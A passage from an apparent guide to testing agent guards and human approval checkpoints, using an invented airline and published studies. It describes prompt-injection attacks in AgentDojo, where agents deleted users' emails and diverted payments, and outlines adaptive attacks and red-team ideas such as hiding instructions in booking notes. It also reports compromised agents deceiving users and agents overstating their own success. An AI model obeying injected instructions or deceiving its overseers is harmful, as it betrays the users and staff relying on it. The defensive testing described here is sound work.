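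A guard is harder to test when attacks rarely succeed without it, because an agent that ignores the injected instruction never tests the guard. In 122 of the 288 banking runs, the Gemma agent proposed a call that would have served the attacker, and NOMOS blocked all 122. The other 166 runs did not test how the guard handles such a call. The airline should therefore also send the attacker's calls directly to the guard, without relying on a model to propose them.

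The measured rate of attack success can be too high or too low. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, NOMOS reported a rate of 10.5% in the Slack setting. The guard had blocked every malicious call in all 11 runs counted as successes, but AgentDojo scored that goal by the calls the agent attempted. In office work, the agent deleted 37 of the user's emails on an attacker's orders across eight runs. None of these runs counted as a successful attack, because the attacker's full goal also required sending data out, which the guard had stopped. Payments that the agent diverted to someone in the account's history weren't counted either. After each attack run, the airline should therefore compare its whole test database with the earlier copy and account for every change.

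Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack, so a fixed set of attacks cannot show that a guard is robust. They recommend testing with attackers who know the defence and adapt to it. NOMOS's developers tried one such attack, with injected text claiming that the user had approved the payment and knew the recipient. It never got money to the attacker's account, because the guard does not take facts from text. They did not test an attacker who first sends the victim a small payment, which would put the attacker in the account's history and therefore on the list of permitted recipients.

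The airline's attacker could do something similar. R3 allows email only to the address on the booking, so someone who can change that address on the airline's website will receive whatever R3 lets through. Testers who know the guard's code should look for ways to make such changes to the records, and should also hide instructions in booking notes. They should also try splitting refunds across several bookings, since R2's limit applies to the customer.

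### Why a block can help one score and hurt another

With the same guard design, NOMOS raised success on the airline tasks of τ²-bench but lowered benign utility in every AgentDojo setting. The results differ because the tasks have different requirements.

On the airline tasks, a violation usually makes the run fail, because the tools will carry out a forbidden cancellation and change the database. If a guard blocks the cancellation, the agent can still explain the rule or find a permitted alternative. Many tasks also have no change as their correct outcome. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, NOMOS raised success from 22.8% to 46.8% (117 of 250 runs), but the agent attempted only 28 changes that the guard let through, so at least 89 of the successful runs changed nothing. The overall success rate doesn't show that the agent improved mostly by no longer making forbidden changes, rather than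 by getting better at booking. Reporting success separately for tasks that require a refusal and tasks that require a change would show the difference.

When a guard blocks a legitimate step in an AgentDojo user task, the agent usually fails the task. How many tasks fail this way depends on how often the rule misclassifies legitimate work as an attack.

| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, NOMOS | Benign utility, no defence | Benign utility, NOMOS |
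|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

NOMOS's rules for these settings mostly check whether the user named the person, address or page the agent is about to act on. Bank customers usually name the people they pay, or have paid them before. But a Slack user may ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted, which requires opening a link the user never mentioned. The rule cannot distinguish this from an injected instruction to open a link. With 20 travel tasks and 16 banking tasks, the losses in those settings could be due to chance, but the losses in office work and Slack could not.

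Blocking an injection can also help the agent complete the user's task. In the banking tests, utility under attack was slightly higher with NOMOS than without it, because blocked injections no longer diverted the agent from paying the bill.

The invented airline resembles the settings where guards interfere less with legitimate requests. Its customers identify the booking they want changed, and R1 and R2 read only that customer's records. The rule that restricts reading to the customer's own bookings could interfere more, since it will stop a parent who booked through a child's account. The airline should include such customers in the full runs.

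### Auditing each guard's precision

Overall results can improve even when one of the guards does harm. Reddy and colleagues audited five candidate guards by comparing each blocked call with the reference solution for the task, and counted a block as false if the reference solution included the same call.

| Guard | Blocks | Correct | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% |
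| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% |

Together, the five guards were right in 257 of 320 blocks (80%), but this overall rate hides the fact that the baggage guard was wrong 19 times out of 20. Reddy and colleagues still included it among the four guards in the main experiment, where the other three more than made up for its errors. They left out the fifth candidate, basic economy.

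High precision does not guarantee that a guard helps the agent complete tasks. When Reddy and colleagues removed the guards one at a time, success fell only when they removed the cancellation guard, and then by just two points. It rose by four points when they removed the passenger guard, although all nine of its blocks were correct. Differences this small could be due to chance on 50 tasks, so the test only weakly supports the paper's claim that the cancellation guard produced nearly all of the gain.

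The precision a guard needs depends on the costs of the two mistakes. With L as the loss from a violation and F as the loss from a false block, a guard pays for itself if:

precision > F ÷ (L + F)

The airline estimated earlier that a wrong cancellation costs $300 and a wrongly refused one costs $50, so the cancellation guard needs a precision above 14% to save more than it costs. A wrong baggage change costs only $20. If a false block also costs $50 there, the baggage guard needs a precision above 71%. With Reddy and colleagues' record of 2 correct blocks out of 42, the baggage guard would save $40 and cost $2,000.

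Reference solutions are an imperfect standard for auditing guards. In one airline task from *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, the reference solution upgraded a basic-economy booking and then changed its flights. The agent requested the flight change first, while the booking was still basic economy, and the guard correctly refused. An audit that compared the agent's calls with the reference solution but ignored their order would record a false block. An audit can also miss a real false block if the reference solution did not need the call that the guard wrongly stopped.

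Someone who knows the airline's policy should read each blocked call and decide whether the policy forbids it. Comparing the blocked calls with a second set of rules is not enough, because both sets may share a mistake, as NOMOS's did on cabin upgrades. The same person should also read a sample of the calls that the guard allowed, since any violations it missed will be among those.

### What zero failures prove

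If the guards pass every test, that sets only an upper limit on their failure rate, as with the run of correct cancellations in the cost test. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so 300 runs without a failure rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. The rate could still be just below 1%, which would mean almost one wrong refund a day for an airline that pays 100 refunds a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

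The bound is too low when runs repeat the same tasks. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 60 tasks with five attempts each. If the agent always passes or always fails a given task, four of the five attempts add no information, so the airline has only 60 independent results and the upper limit rises to 4.9%. Real repetitions fall between this case and full independence, because the model's output varies but the booking, the rule and the customer's aim stay the same.

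NOMOS's zero on AgentDojo banking comes from running 16 user tasks twice with each of nine attacker goals, for 288 runs in total. If all the runs were independent, the upper limit would be about 1%. Counting each combination of task and goal once leaves 144 results and a limit of 2.1%. If the outcome depended only on the user task, there would be 16 independent results and a limit of 17%. The table doesn't show what the true limit is, but a deployer should not quote 1%.

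The same arithmetic applies to precision, on which both guards scored 100%. If the blocks were independent, the cancellation guard's 161 correct blocks would put its share of false blocks below 1.8%, but the passenger guard's nine would only put its share below 28%.

Fixing a fault and repeating the same tests weakens the evidence further, because the programmer has now fitted the guard to those tests. The airline can hide a third of its tasks from the programmers and use those tasks only to test the version it intends to release. If that version fails, the airline needs new tasks to test the next one.

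The bound also applies only to the mix of runs in the test. For example, 300 random conversations may not include a customer whose refunds total exactly $500. A test case written for that total needs only one run to show how the guard handles it, because a deterministic guard will give the same answer to the same input after release.

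## Building the human checkpoint

Even after the guards pass their tests, some of the airline's cancellations and refunds comply with R1 and R2 but still need a person's decision. The program must hold each of these calls until the decision arrives. By then the booking may have changed, or the reviewer may have gone home.

### Where a person can step in

The research company Gartner recommends human checkpoints before an action, in the middle of a task, before the release of an output, and on a sample of finished cases, according to a summary by ITmedia (2026). A person can also review the agent's plan before any work starts.

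| Position | What the person can still change | Delay | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | The goal, the steps and the limits | One wait at the start | Long tasks whose steps are known in advance |
| Before an action | Whether the action runs, and its arguments | A wait for every held action | Costly or irreversible actions, such as cancellations |
| When the agent is unsure | The remaining steps | A wait only when a question arises | Missing facts and ambiguous requests |
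| Before an output goes out | The text, and whether anyone receives it | A wait between finishing and delivery | Free-text emails |
| A sample afterwards | Later cases, and this one if staff can reverse it | None | Frequent, cheap actions, such as baggage changes |

A checkpoint that looks well placed in the design can still come too late. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn that an approval prompt may appear after the meaningful decision has been made. This would happen at the airline if the agent told a customer "your booking is cancelled" and then asked for approval, because a reviewer who refused would have to go back on what the airline had told the customer.

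When the agent is unsure, the right person to ask depends on the question. At an airline, for example, only the customer knows which of two bookings they meant, and only staff can decide whether to make an exception. The program should treat customer confirmation and staff approval as separate, so that a customer's "yes, go ahead" never counts as the airline's approval.

Gartner points out that a check on outputs works only if the program can withhold them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the agent does the work and a person inspects the result before the program commits it. This is easy for a code change, which can wait as a draft. An email can also wait if the agent's tool writes it to an outbox instead of straight to the mail server.

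### What starts a review

Code can decide when to call a person, using facts that the agent does not control:

- A fixed type of action always starts a review. The airline uses this for cancellations.
- An amount above a threshold starts one, with a running total as in R2.
- A guard returns hold, for example when an email contains another customer's booking reference.
- The call is unusual, such as a refund more than twice the median for its reason code.
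- A random draw selects the call. Checking 2% of the airline's 600 daily baggage changes means 12 reviews, or 36 minutes of work.

Of these triggers, only the random sample measures errors among actions that nothing else flagged. The program should draw it after the agent has acted, so that the agent cannot behave differently for the selected cases. Gartner would also send some subjects, including complaints and legal matters, to a person however confident the agent is. A program usually needs a model to recognise those subjects, so this trigger will sometimes miss them.

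Both Gartner and Zhou and colleagues also list low confidence as a trigger. This works only if agents can judge their own success, which they do poorly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents attempted 100 programming tasks, and a second agent built on the same model inspected each result and estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of its attempts succeeded. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Across all the methods tested, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, so a rule that sent only work below 70% to a person would have let most of the failures through.

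The agents' inflated estimates were barely higher for successes than for failures, so raising the threshold would help the deployer little. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure in 51% to 58% of comparisons, where guessing gives 50%. Asking for estimates during the work did not help much either. The agents usually lost confidence as they worked, but by nearly the same amount whether they were about to succeed or fail.

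Other work is somewhat more favourable. In *Agentic Uncertainty*, telling the second agent to look for bugs cut the share of failures with a high estimate from 72% to 45%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that stated confidence can help to rank cases, but must be recalibrated against outcomes before it can be treated as a probability. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained small models in text games to give more accurate estimates. The models learned to predict earlier which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at a task would fail. The airline needs warnings about individual attempts, because most of its cancellations are the same task with different customers.

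These experiments did not involve customer service, and newer models may do better. Until its own logs show that they do, the airline can add a review when an estimate is low but should never remove one because an estimate is high.

### The pause, step by step

Suppose the agent proposes cancelling booking K7M2QX, and the guard for R1 passes the call.

1. The program stores the call in its standard form, with the revision of the booking, the versions of the rules, the customer's identity, the time of the request and an expiry time. It also saves the conversation, so that the same run can continue later.
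2. It stops the run. The agent may tell the customer that staff are checking the request, but not that the booking is cancelled.
3. It notifies a named reviewer who is not the requester.
4. The reviewer approves, rejects or edits the call.
5. The program runs the guard again on fresh records, with the original request time for R1's 24 hours.
6. If the guard still passes the call, the program marks the approval as used and executes the stored arguments, both in one database transaction.
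7. It logs what the reviewer saw, the decision, the reviewer's identity, the times and the result.

The requester is whoever wants the action, normally the customer. An employee who uses the agent on a customer's behalf becomes the requester and cannot approve the action. The program should take the reviewer's identity from their login. The agent must also have no access to the approval function, or an agent with a stray credential could approve its own calls.

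When a reviewer edits a call, the guard has to check the edited call like any other. If the reviewer corrects the booking reference, for example, the earlier check of R1 was for the wrong booking. The agent also needs to know what changed. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation of a widely used framework for building agents, advises developers to keep edits small, because a large one may lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool again. For a large change, the reviewer should reject the call and explain why.

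In step 6 the program executes the stored call instead of asking the model to propose it again, because the model might produce different arguments the second time. Marking the approval as used prevents a retry from cancelling or paying twice. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called EffectMatch that marks the approval as used before making the first change. If the program then crashes, a second attempt needs a new approval. If a payment service's reply is lost, EffectMatch also stops later steps until somebody has established what happened. The airline's agent, for example, would not confirm a refund that may not have gone out.

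The action may also do more than the reviewer approved. In an example from EffectMatch's developers, someone approves marking an invoice as paid, and an automatic database rule adds an unapproved notification. EffectMatch runs the change in an open transaction, compares everything that changed with the approved result, and commits only if they match. In the developers' tests, which injected faults into 12 business tasks, it rejected all 117 runs with a wrong result and accepted all 36 clean runs. The method depends on a complete list of the places where changes can appear. It also cannot reverse a payment made by an outside service, so for refunds the airline could only detect a mismatch afterwards.

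### Approval functions from three vendors

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes `waitForApproval()`, which pauses a workflow on the company's servers. The wait can last for months without keeping the agent running. In the example, the workflow validates an expense claim, waits up to seven days for a decision and then processes the claim. Separate methods approve or reject a waiting workflow by its identifier.

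The airline would have to add several things to this example. The approve method receives the approver's name as an argument, so the airline's software has to fill it in from the login. The example validates the claim only before the wait, so the airline would have to validate it again afterwards. The basic example also processes the expense without checking whether an approval came back, although the documentation's section on time-outs includes this check. A developer who copies the example should add the check and test what happens when nobody answers.

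OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* uses a `cancel_order` tool much like the airline's. If the developer sets `needsApproval` to true, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, then returns the pending items along with the state needed to resume. The application approves or rejects each item and continues the same run. The code sample approves every item in a loop without asking anyone, so the developer has to add the human review step.

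The application can save the state and load it days later. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the saved state includes the application's own context, so developers should keep secrets out of it. They should also store a version number with the state, because a run may pause under one version of the software and resume under another.

LangChain's functions let a reviewer approve, edit or reject a tool call, or respond in place of the tool. Responding is for tools that ask a person a question. A reviewer should not use it to refuse a refund, since the model receives the response as a successful result.

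LangChain also lets the developer write a condition that decides whether a tool call pauses for review. The condition runs again when the agent resumes, and if it no longer requires a pause, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. Suppose the airline holds refunds above twice the median. A $210 refund pauses when the median is $100, and a member of staff rejects it. If the median has risen to $106 by the time the agent resumes, the condition is false and the refund goes ahead. The airline should save the original hold verdict with the call and have the condition read it.

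### Time-outs and absent reviewers

If nobody answers an approval request, the action should not run. OpenAI recommends this for agents that do security testing, and IMDA for agents in general. Cloudflare's example sends a reminder after four hours and escalates after 24, each time checking first that the workflow is still waiting.

Those intervals suit expense claims better than flights. The airline could remind the reviewer after 15 minutes, pass the request to a named deputy after 30, and let it expire after four hours or one hour before departure, whichever comes first. Like the reviewer, the deputy must not be the requester.

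When a request expires, the program should put it in a queue for staff, with the original request time, and tell the customer. It should not treat the expiry as a refusal. If a customer made the request 23 hours after buying a non-refundable ticket and had to ask again, R1 would block the new request, and the customer would lose the fare because the airline was short of staff.

### Stale approvals

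A genuine approval can be out of date by the time the system acts on it. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) demonstrates this with live agents. One session read a protected file and queued a change for approval. A second session got its own approval and saved a newer version. When the first approval came through, the program checked the requester, the file, the type of operation and whether the permission was still in force. It did not check whether the file had changed, so it overwrote the newer version.

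*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists what to recheck, in a single step, immediately before an action takes effect: the thing being changed, the policy, the approver's authority, the scope, and whether anyone has already used the approval. EffectMatch ties each approval to much the same facts and gives it an expiry time.

If the airline voided an approval whenever anything in the booking changed, the request would go back to the reviewer even if the passenger had only chosen a meal during the wait. A looser rule is to compare only the fields that the reviewer saw. If any of them has changed, the reviewer decides again. If only other fields have changed, the program relies on the second run of the guard, then cancels the booking only if its revision is still the one that the guard read.

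### Batches and sub-agents

A model can propose several calls in one turn. LangChain's default mode puts them all into one request, and the application has to return the decisions in the same order. A list in the wrong order could approve a call that the reviewer meant to reject. For new agents, LangChain recommends its other mode, in which each decision carries the identifier of its call. Even in that mode, if the application sends several answers at once and one is invalid, the tools with valid answers may run but still appear to be waiting. Answering again then runs them a second time, unless each approval works only once.

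OpenAI's software lets a reviewer approve a tool for the rest of the run. If a customer wants to cancel two bookings and the reviewer uses this option on the first, the second goes through without review. The airline should turn the option off for any tool whose floor is hold.

Agents may also hand work to other agents. In OpenAI's software, a held call inside a sub-agent appears in the main run's list of pending approvals, so reviewers need only one queue. Both starting the sub-agent and using each of its tools can require approval, and approving the start does not approve later calls. Each approval request should identify the agent that proposed the call and the customer it was working for.

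If the second agent belongs to another company, the two may communicate through a protocol such as Agent2Agent, which lets a task pause for further input. Zhu and Cai point out that such protocols do not establish that the other agent can be trusted. The first agent might supply the input itself without asking anyone. The software that runs the refund tool should therefore look up the approval in the airline's records and ignore any approval reported in a message.

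### What the request shows

A short prompt such as "Allow the agent to send report.csv to the auditor?" can hide the reason for refusing. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but an instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into the file. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so a reviewer can see the violation only by comparing the file's contents with the user's original restriction.

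Hossain and colleagues tested four request designs with 80 volunteers, 20 per design. Each volunteer decided on 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's restrictions.

| The request showed | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
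| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last two designs differ only in how they arrange the facts, and the difference in forbidden approvals could be chance (the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more). The study is stronger evidence for showing arguments and history than for any particular layout. The statement of the combined effect came from software that records the agent's calls, not from the agent's account of them. In a separate test, this software caught 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), so a reviewer who relied on the statement alone would have had no warning of the other 13.

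The airline's request for K7M2QX could look like this. Code fills in every field from the booking database, the flight's seat inventory and the conversation log.

| Field | Request to the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Target | Booking K7M2QX, one passenger, Lisbon to Oslo, Friday 07:40. The customer has no other upcoming bookings |
| Current state | Confirmed, no leg flown, non-refundable, $310, bought Sunday 12:00 |
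| Exact change | Status changes from confirmed to cancelled, and seat 22A goes back on sale. No money moves; a refund would need its own approval |
| Why it is here | Every cancellation needs a person's approval |
| Customer's words | Monday 10:03: "I can't fly on Friday any more. Can you sort this out?" |
| Evidence | R1 passed: no leg flown, booking 22 hours 5 minutes old at the request (Monday 10:05). The agent has read only this booking |
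| Undo | Staff can restore the booking until someone buys the seat. Two seats are left on the flight |
| Decision | Approve, edit or reject with a message, by Monday 14:05 |

An agent's summary would probably have read "Customer requests cancellation, eligible under the 24-hour rule". The rule permits the cancellation, but the customer never asked for one and may want a later flight. The reviewer can see this from the quotation and reject the call with the message "Ask whether the customer wants a new date." If the request includes the agent's explanation at all, it should come last and be labelled, since the agent may have misread the customer.

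The program should show the customer's words as plain text, separate from the airline's fields. Otherwise a customer could write a line that looks like a passed check. The program should also show missing evidence as missing. If the flight records are unavailable, "no leg flown" would be a guess, and the guard should already have blocked the call.

For emails, the most useful evidence is the list of bookings the agent read during the conversation, because an email to the right address may still contain details from somebody else's record, just as the auditor's file contained the raw rows.

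### Reviewing the plan

A long task can need dozens of approvals, and *Trustworthy agents*, by Anthropic, acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a Plan Mode in which the user reviews, edits and approves the whole plan before anything happens, and can still intervene later. Anthropic finds that the overall strategy tends to be what users most want to judge.

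Corrections also take less time when review comes early. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmation at selected points during a task with a single confirmation at the end. The extra confirmations saved the most time when the agent erred early, made little difference for errors in the middle, and slightly lengthened the task when errors came late. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), the agent checks a plan for ambiguities before executing it and asks the user about any important choice that is still unresolved.

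But a plan leaves out much of what the agent later does. In the system that *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested with users, the model turns each step into an action and fills in the arguments only at execution. A step such as "refund the customer" doesn't specify the amount or the booking. The agent also learns things after the review, sometimes from text an attacker wrote. For example, Hossain and colleagues' invoice agent could have had a good plan to send the summary totals.

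Approving a plan can also change the session's permissions in ways the user doesn't expect. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that approval is not blanket permission, and that it moves the session into a different permission mode that depends on the option the user picks. One option has the user review every edit. Another lets a classifier handle permissions, which the handbook stresses is neither a sandbox nor a guarantee. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture, does not treat a plan as authorisation until the program has attached the necessary policy decisions, and it records the actual execution separately.

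Approving a plan is therefore safe to the extent that code can hold the agent to it. Suppose a storm grounds a flight, and a manager wants the agent to refund all 60 passengers. "Refund everyone on the flight" is too loose to enforce, so the program can list the 60 bookings with each amount and the total, putting unusually large amounts at the top. The manager's one approval then covers 60 exact calls. Each can run only once, and the guard still checks it against R2. If the agent proposes another refund or a different amount, the call waits for a person.

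## Testing whether reviewers catch wrong actions

The cost test assumed that reviewers catch 70% of wrong cancellations. A clear request makes that more likely, but the airline will not know the true figure until it measures it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes between controls that exist on paper, those that someone has observed in operation, and those that change outcomes. A log in which a named employee approves every cancellation is evidence that the checkpoint operates, but not that it has ever stopped a mistake.

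Automation bias is only one reason reviewers approve wrong actions. They may also be tired after fifty similar requests, or have 90 seconds for a decision that needs three minutes. Some, such as a new employee who has never handled a delay claim, lack the knowledge to see the mistake.

These problems are older than AI agents. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators lose the practice they need to take over from a failing machine when it normally does the routine work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recounts later research that found people monitor a reliable machine less closely. Hossain and colleagues cite studies from 2010 and 2012 in which people accepted consent dialogs that looked familiar and few understood the permission screens of the apps they installed. This history is a reason to expect mistakes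 from people who supervise agents, but it doesn't show how often they will make them.

### What people miss when they supervise agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest recent experiment, in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. Part of that decline may come from differences between testers, since people who approve without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

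The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little at stake, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result when it made a screening model the default in place of these prompts, so it had an interest in a low figure.

Other groups of reviewers have caught more. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who decided on every action approved 40% of these overreaching actions. Of these participants, 88% let the assistant telephone the airport, but only 21% let it announce the trip publicly. Some approvals were probably not oversights, because a participant may have wanted the $12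 travel insurance that nobody had asked for.

| Study | Reviewers | Share of proposals that were wrong | Wrong proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One planted command per session | 86% |
| Yan | 34 members of the public | 7 of 18 | 40% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 24% to 55%, depending on the request |

Reviewers missed wrong proposals most often in the studies where those proposals were rarest. The studies differ in so many other ways that this could be a coincidence, but a test in which half the proposals are wrong may well overstate how reliably reviewers catch them. Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies vary the share of wrong proposals.

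Plan reviews and action approvals also let errors through in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent works in a web browser. Users can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and decide whether an irreversible action goes ahead. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used it for three tasks at once. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to collect recipes, and ten of 12 to work out the savings from an aquarium pass. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three users noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Reviewing the plan could not have caught this error, because the agent made it later, and the estimate did not require approval because it was not an irreversible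 action.

In a second study, 12 employees judged finished answers. They recognised 39% of the wrong ones when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. In a third study, also with 12 people, a new display helped them find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident about the errors they missed. The groups were small and the tasks differed between displays, so the percentages are rough.

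Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment also found that participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The 36 participants worked on programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a silent defect, which the automatic checks did not detect. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling very sure of their judgement, because they ran general checks that could not reveal the fault. A wrong cancellation that satisfies R1 is a silent defect.

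In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with secretly compromised agents. Only 8.6% noticed, and experts were sometimes easier to deceive.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for manipulative web pages in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent, mainly because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. They also paid less attention to the rest of the page.

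### What approval rates and response times mean

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93%. Most of these commands were probably harmless and right to approve. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They may read plans more carefully, or the plans may more often need changing.

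*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that 70.1% of the software practitioners surveyed said they pay close attention to permission requests. However, Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off the permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review was a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files.

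To audit human oversight, IMDA suggests tracking the override rate, which is the share of actions that reviewers reject or modify, and warns that a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. It may equally be a sign of a good agent. With p and d as in the cost test, and w as the share of correct proposals that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes:

override rate = p × d + (1 − p) × w

| | Good agent, attentive reviewer | Worse agent, inattentive reviewer |
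|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals, p | 0.5% | 4% |
| Catch rate, d | 90% | 14% |
| Wrongful rejections, w | 1% | 1% |
| Override rate | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Wrong actions approved per 1,000 proposals | 0.5 | 34 |

The two override rates are almost the same, but the second airline would carry out almost 70 times as many wrong actions. Changes in the rate are also ambiguous. If it falls from 5% to 2% after a model update, the new model may make fewer errors, or the reviewers may have started to trust it too much.

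IMDA also suggests tracking response times, because a short response time may reflect automation bias or fatigue. A careful review takes at least as long as reading the request. The request for booking K7M2QX has about 130 words, which take roughly half a minute to read, so a reviewer who approved it after five seconds did not read it. A long response time is weaker evidence of care, since the reviewer may have left the window open during a phone call. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the slowest group was not the most accurate.

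IMDA's third suggestion is to look for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues'. The comparison is fair only if the program assigns requests at random. Otherwise the person who handles storm cancellations will look careless for approving nearly every request, even though nearly all of them are correct. The comparison also can't reveal a problem that all the reviewers share.

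### Planting wrong proposals

The airline can measure p, d and w separately only if it knows which proposals are wrong, so it must write some of the proposals itself.

1. **Write the errors.** The owner of the cancellation policy writes wrong proposals that satisfy R1 and R2, since the guards would block any others before a reviewer saw them. In one, the agent cancels the wrong one of a customer's two bookings. In another, the customer had asked to change the date.
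2. **Write correct proposals too.** Some should look odd, such as a customer who cancels an hour after booking. They measure wrongful rejections.
3. **Put both into the normal queue.** Reviewers see them on the usual screen at unpredictable times. The test bookings need records that a reviewer can look up, or careful reviewers will recognise the fakes.
4. **Prevent any real effect.** The program marks each test proposal where reviewers can't see the mark, and never passes a marked call to the live tool, whatever the reviewer decides.
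5. **Vary the share.** The airline plants two errors a day for ten days, then ten a day, then 20. If the catch rate rises with the number, the figure for two a day is the closest to normal work.
6. **Record each decision.** The log needs the verdict, the reason, the time taken and how many requests the reviewer had already handled. Rejecting a wrong proposal for an irrelevant reason does not count as a catch.
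7. **Measure recovery.** For each planted error that a reviewer approves, the program carries out the cancellation in a test copy of the database. The airline then records whether anyone notices in later checks, and whether staff could still have restored the booking at that point.

Reviewers should know that the airline runs such tests, but not which proposals are planted. The airline should use the results first to judge the checkpoint, because a few proposals are weak evidence about one reviewer. A reviewer who normally catches 70% of errors will catch two or fewer of four planted errors about a third of the time.

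Suppose reviewers catch 14 of the 20 errors planted in the first ten days, which is 70%. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for a proportion x measured in n trials, with z = 1.96:

interval = [x + z²/2n ± z × √(x(1 − x)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If reviewers catch 14 of 20 wrong actions (x = 0.7, n = 20), the 95% Wilson interval is 0.668 ± 0.187, or about 48% to 85%. If they catch 140 of 200, it narrows to 63% to 76%. Measuring the rate of wrongful rejections also takes a large sample. One rejection among 20 correct proposals is 5%, with an interval of about 1% to 24%, so a second person should also recheck the real cancellations that reviewers rejected.

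Even with this wide interval, the airline may be able to decide whether to review cancellations. At a catch rate of 48%, reviewing a cancellation saves $5.76 on average, and at 85% it saves $10.20. Both savings exceed the cost of a review, which is $2, or $2.96 including wrongful refusals. The fare above which a review pays for itself is less certain and could be anywhere from $59 to $104. But if the airline's reviewers did no better than Anthropic's testers, each review would save only $1.63, which is less than it costs.

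Twenty errors are too few to show whether reviewers tire during a shift. If they caught nine of ten in the first half of their shifts and five of ten in the second, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The later rounds have more errors and can show whether reviewers tire if the program spreads the errors evenly over each shift.

### Fewer requests, rotation and a second reviewer

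Yan's experiment also tested whether people do better with fewer, better-chosen requests. In one condition, a model first sorted the 18 actions, allowing eight without a prompt and sending the other ten to participants, including all seven that went too far. These participants spent 120 seconds on their decisions, compared with 142 for those who saw every action. They still approved 46% of the seven, compared with 40% in the other group, a difference that could be chance.

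A third condition let participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. This condition blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action. Yan assigned some participants to this condition after the randomised recruitment ended, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

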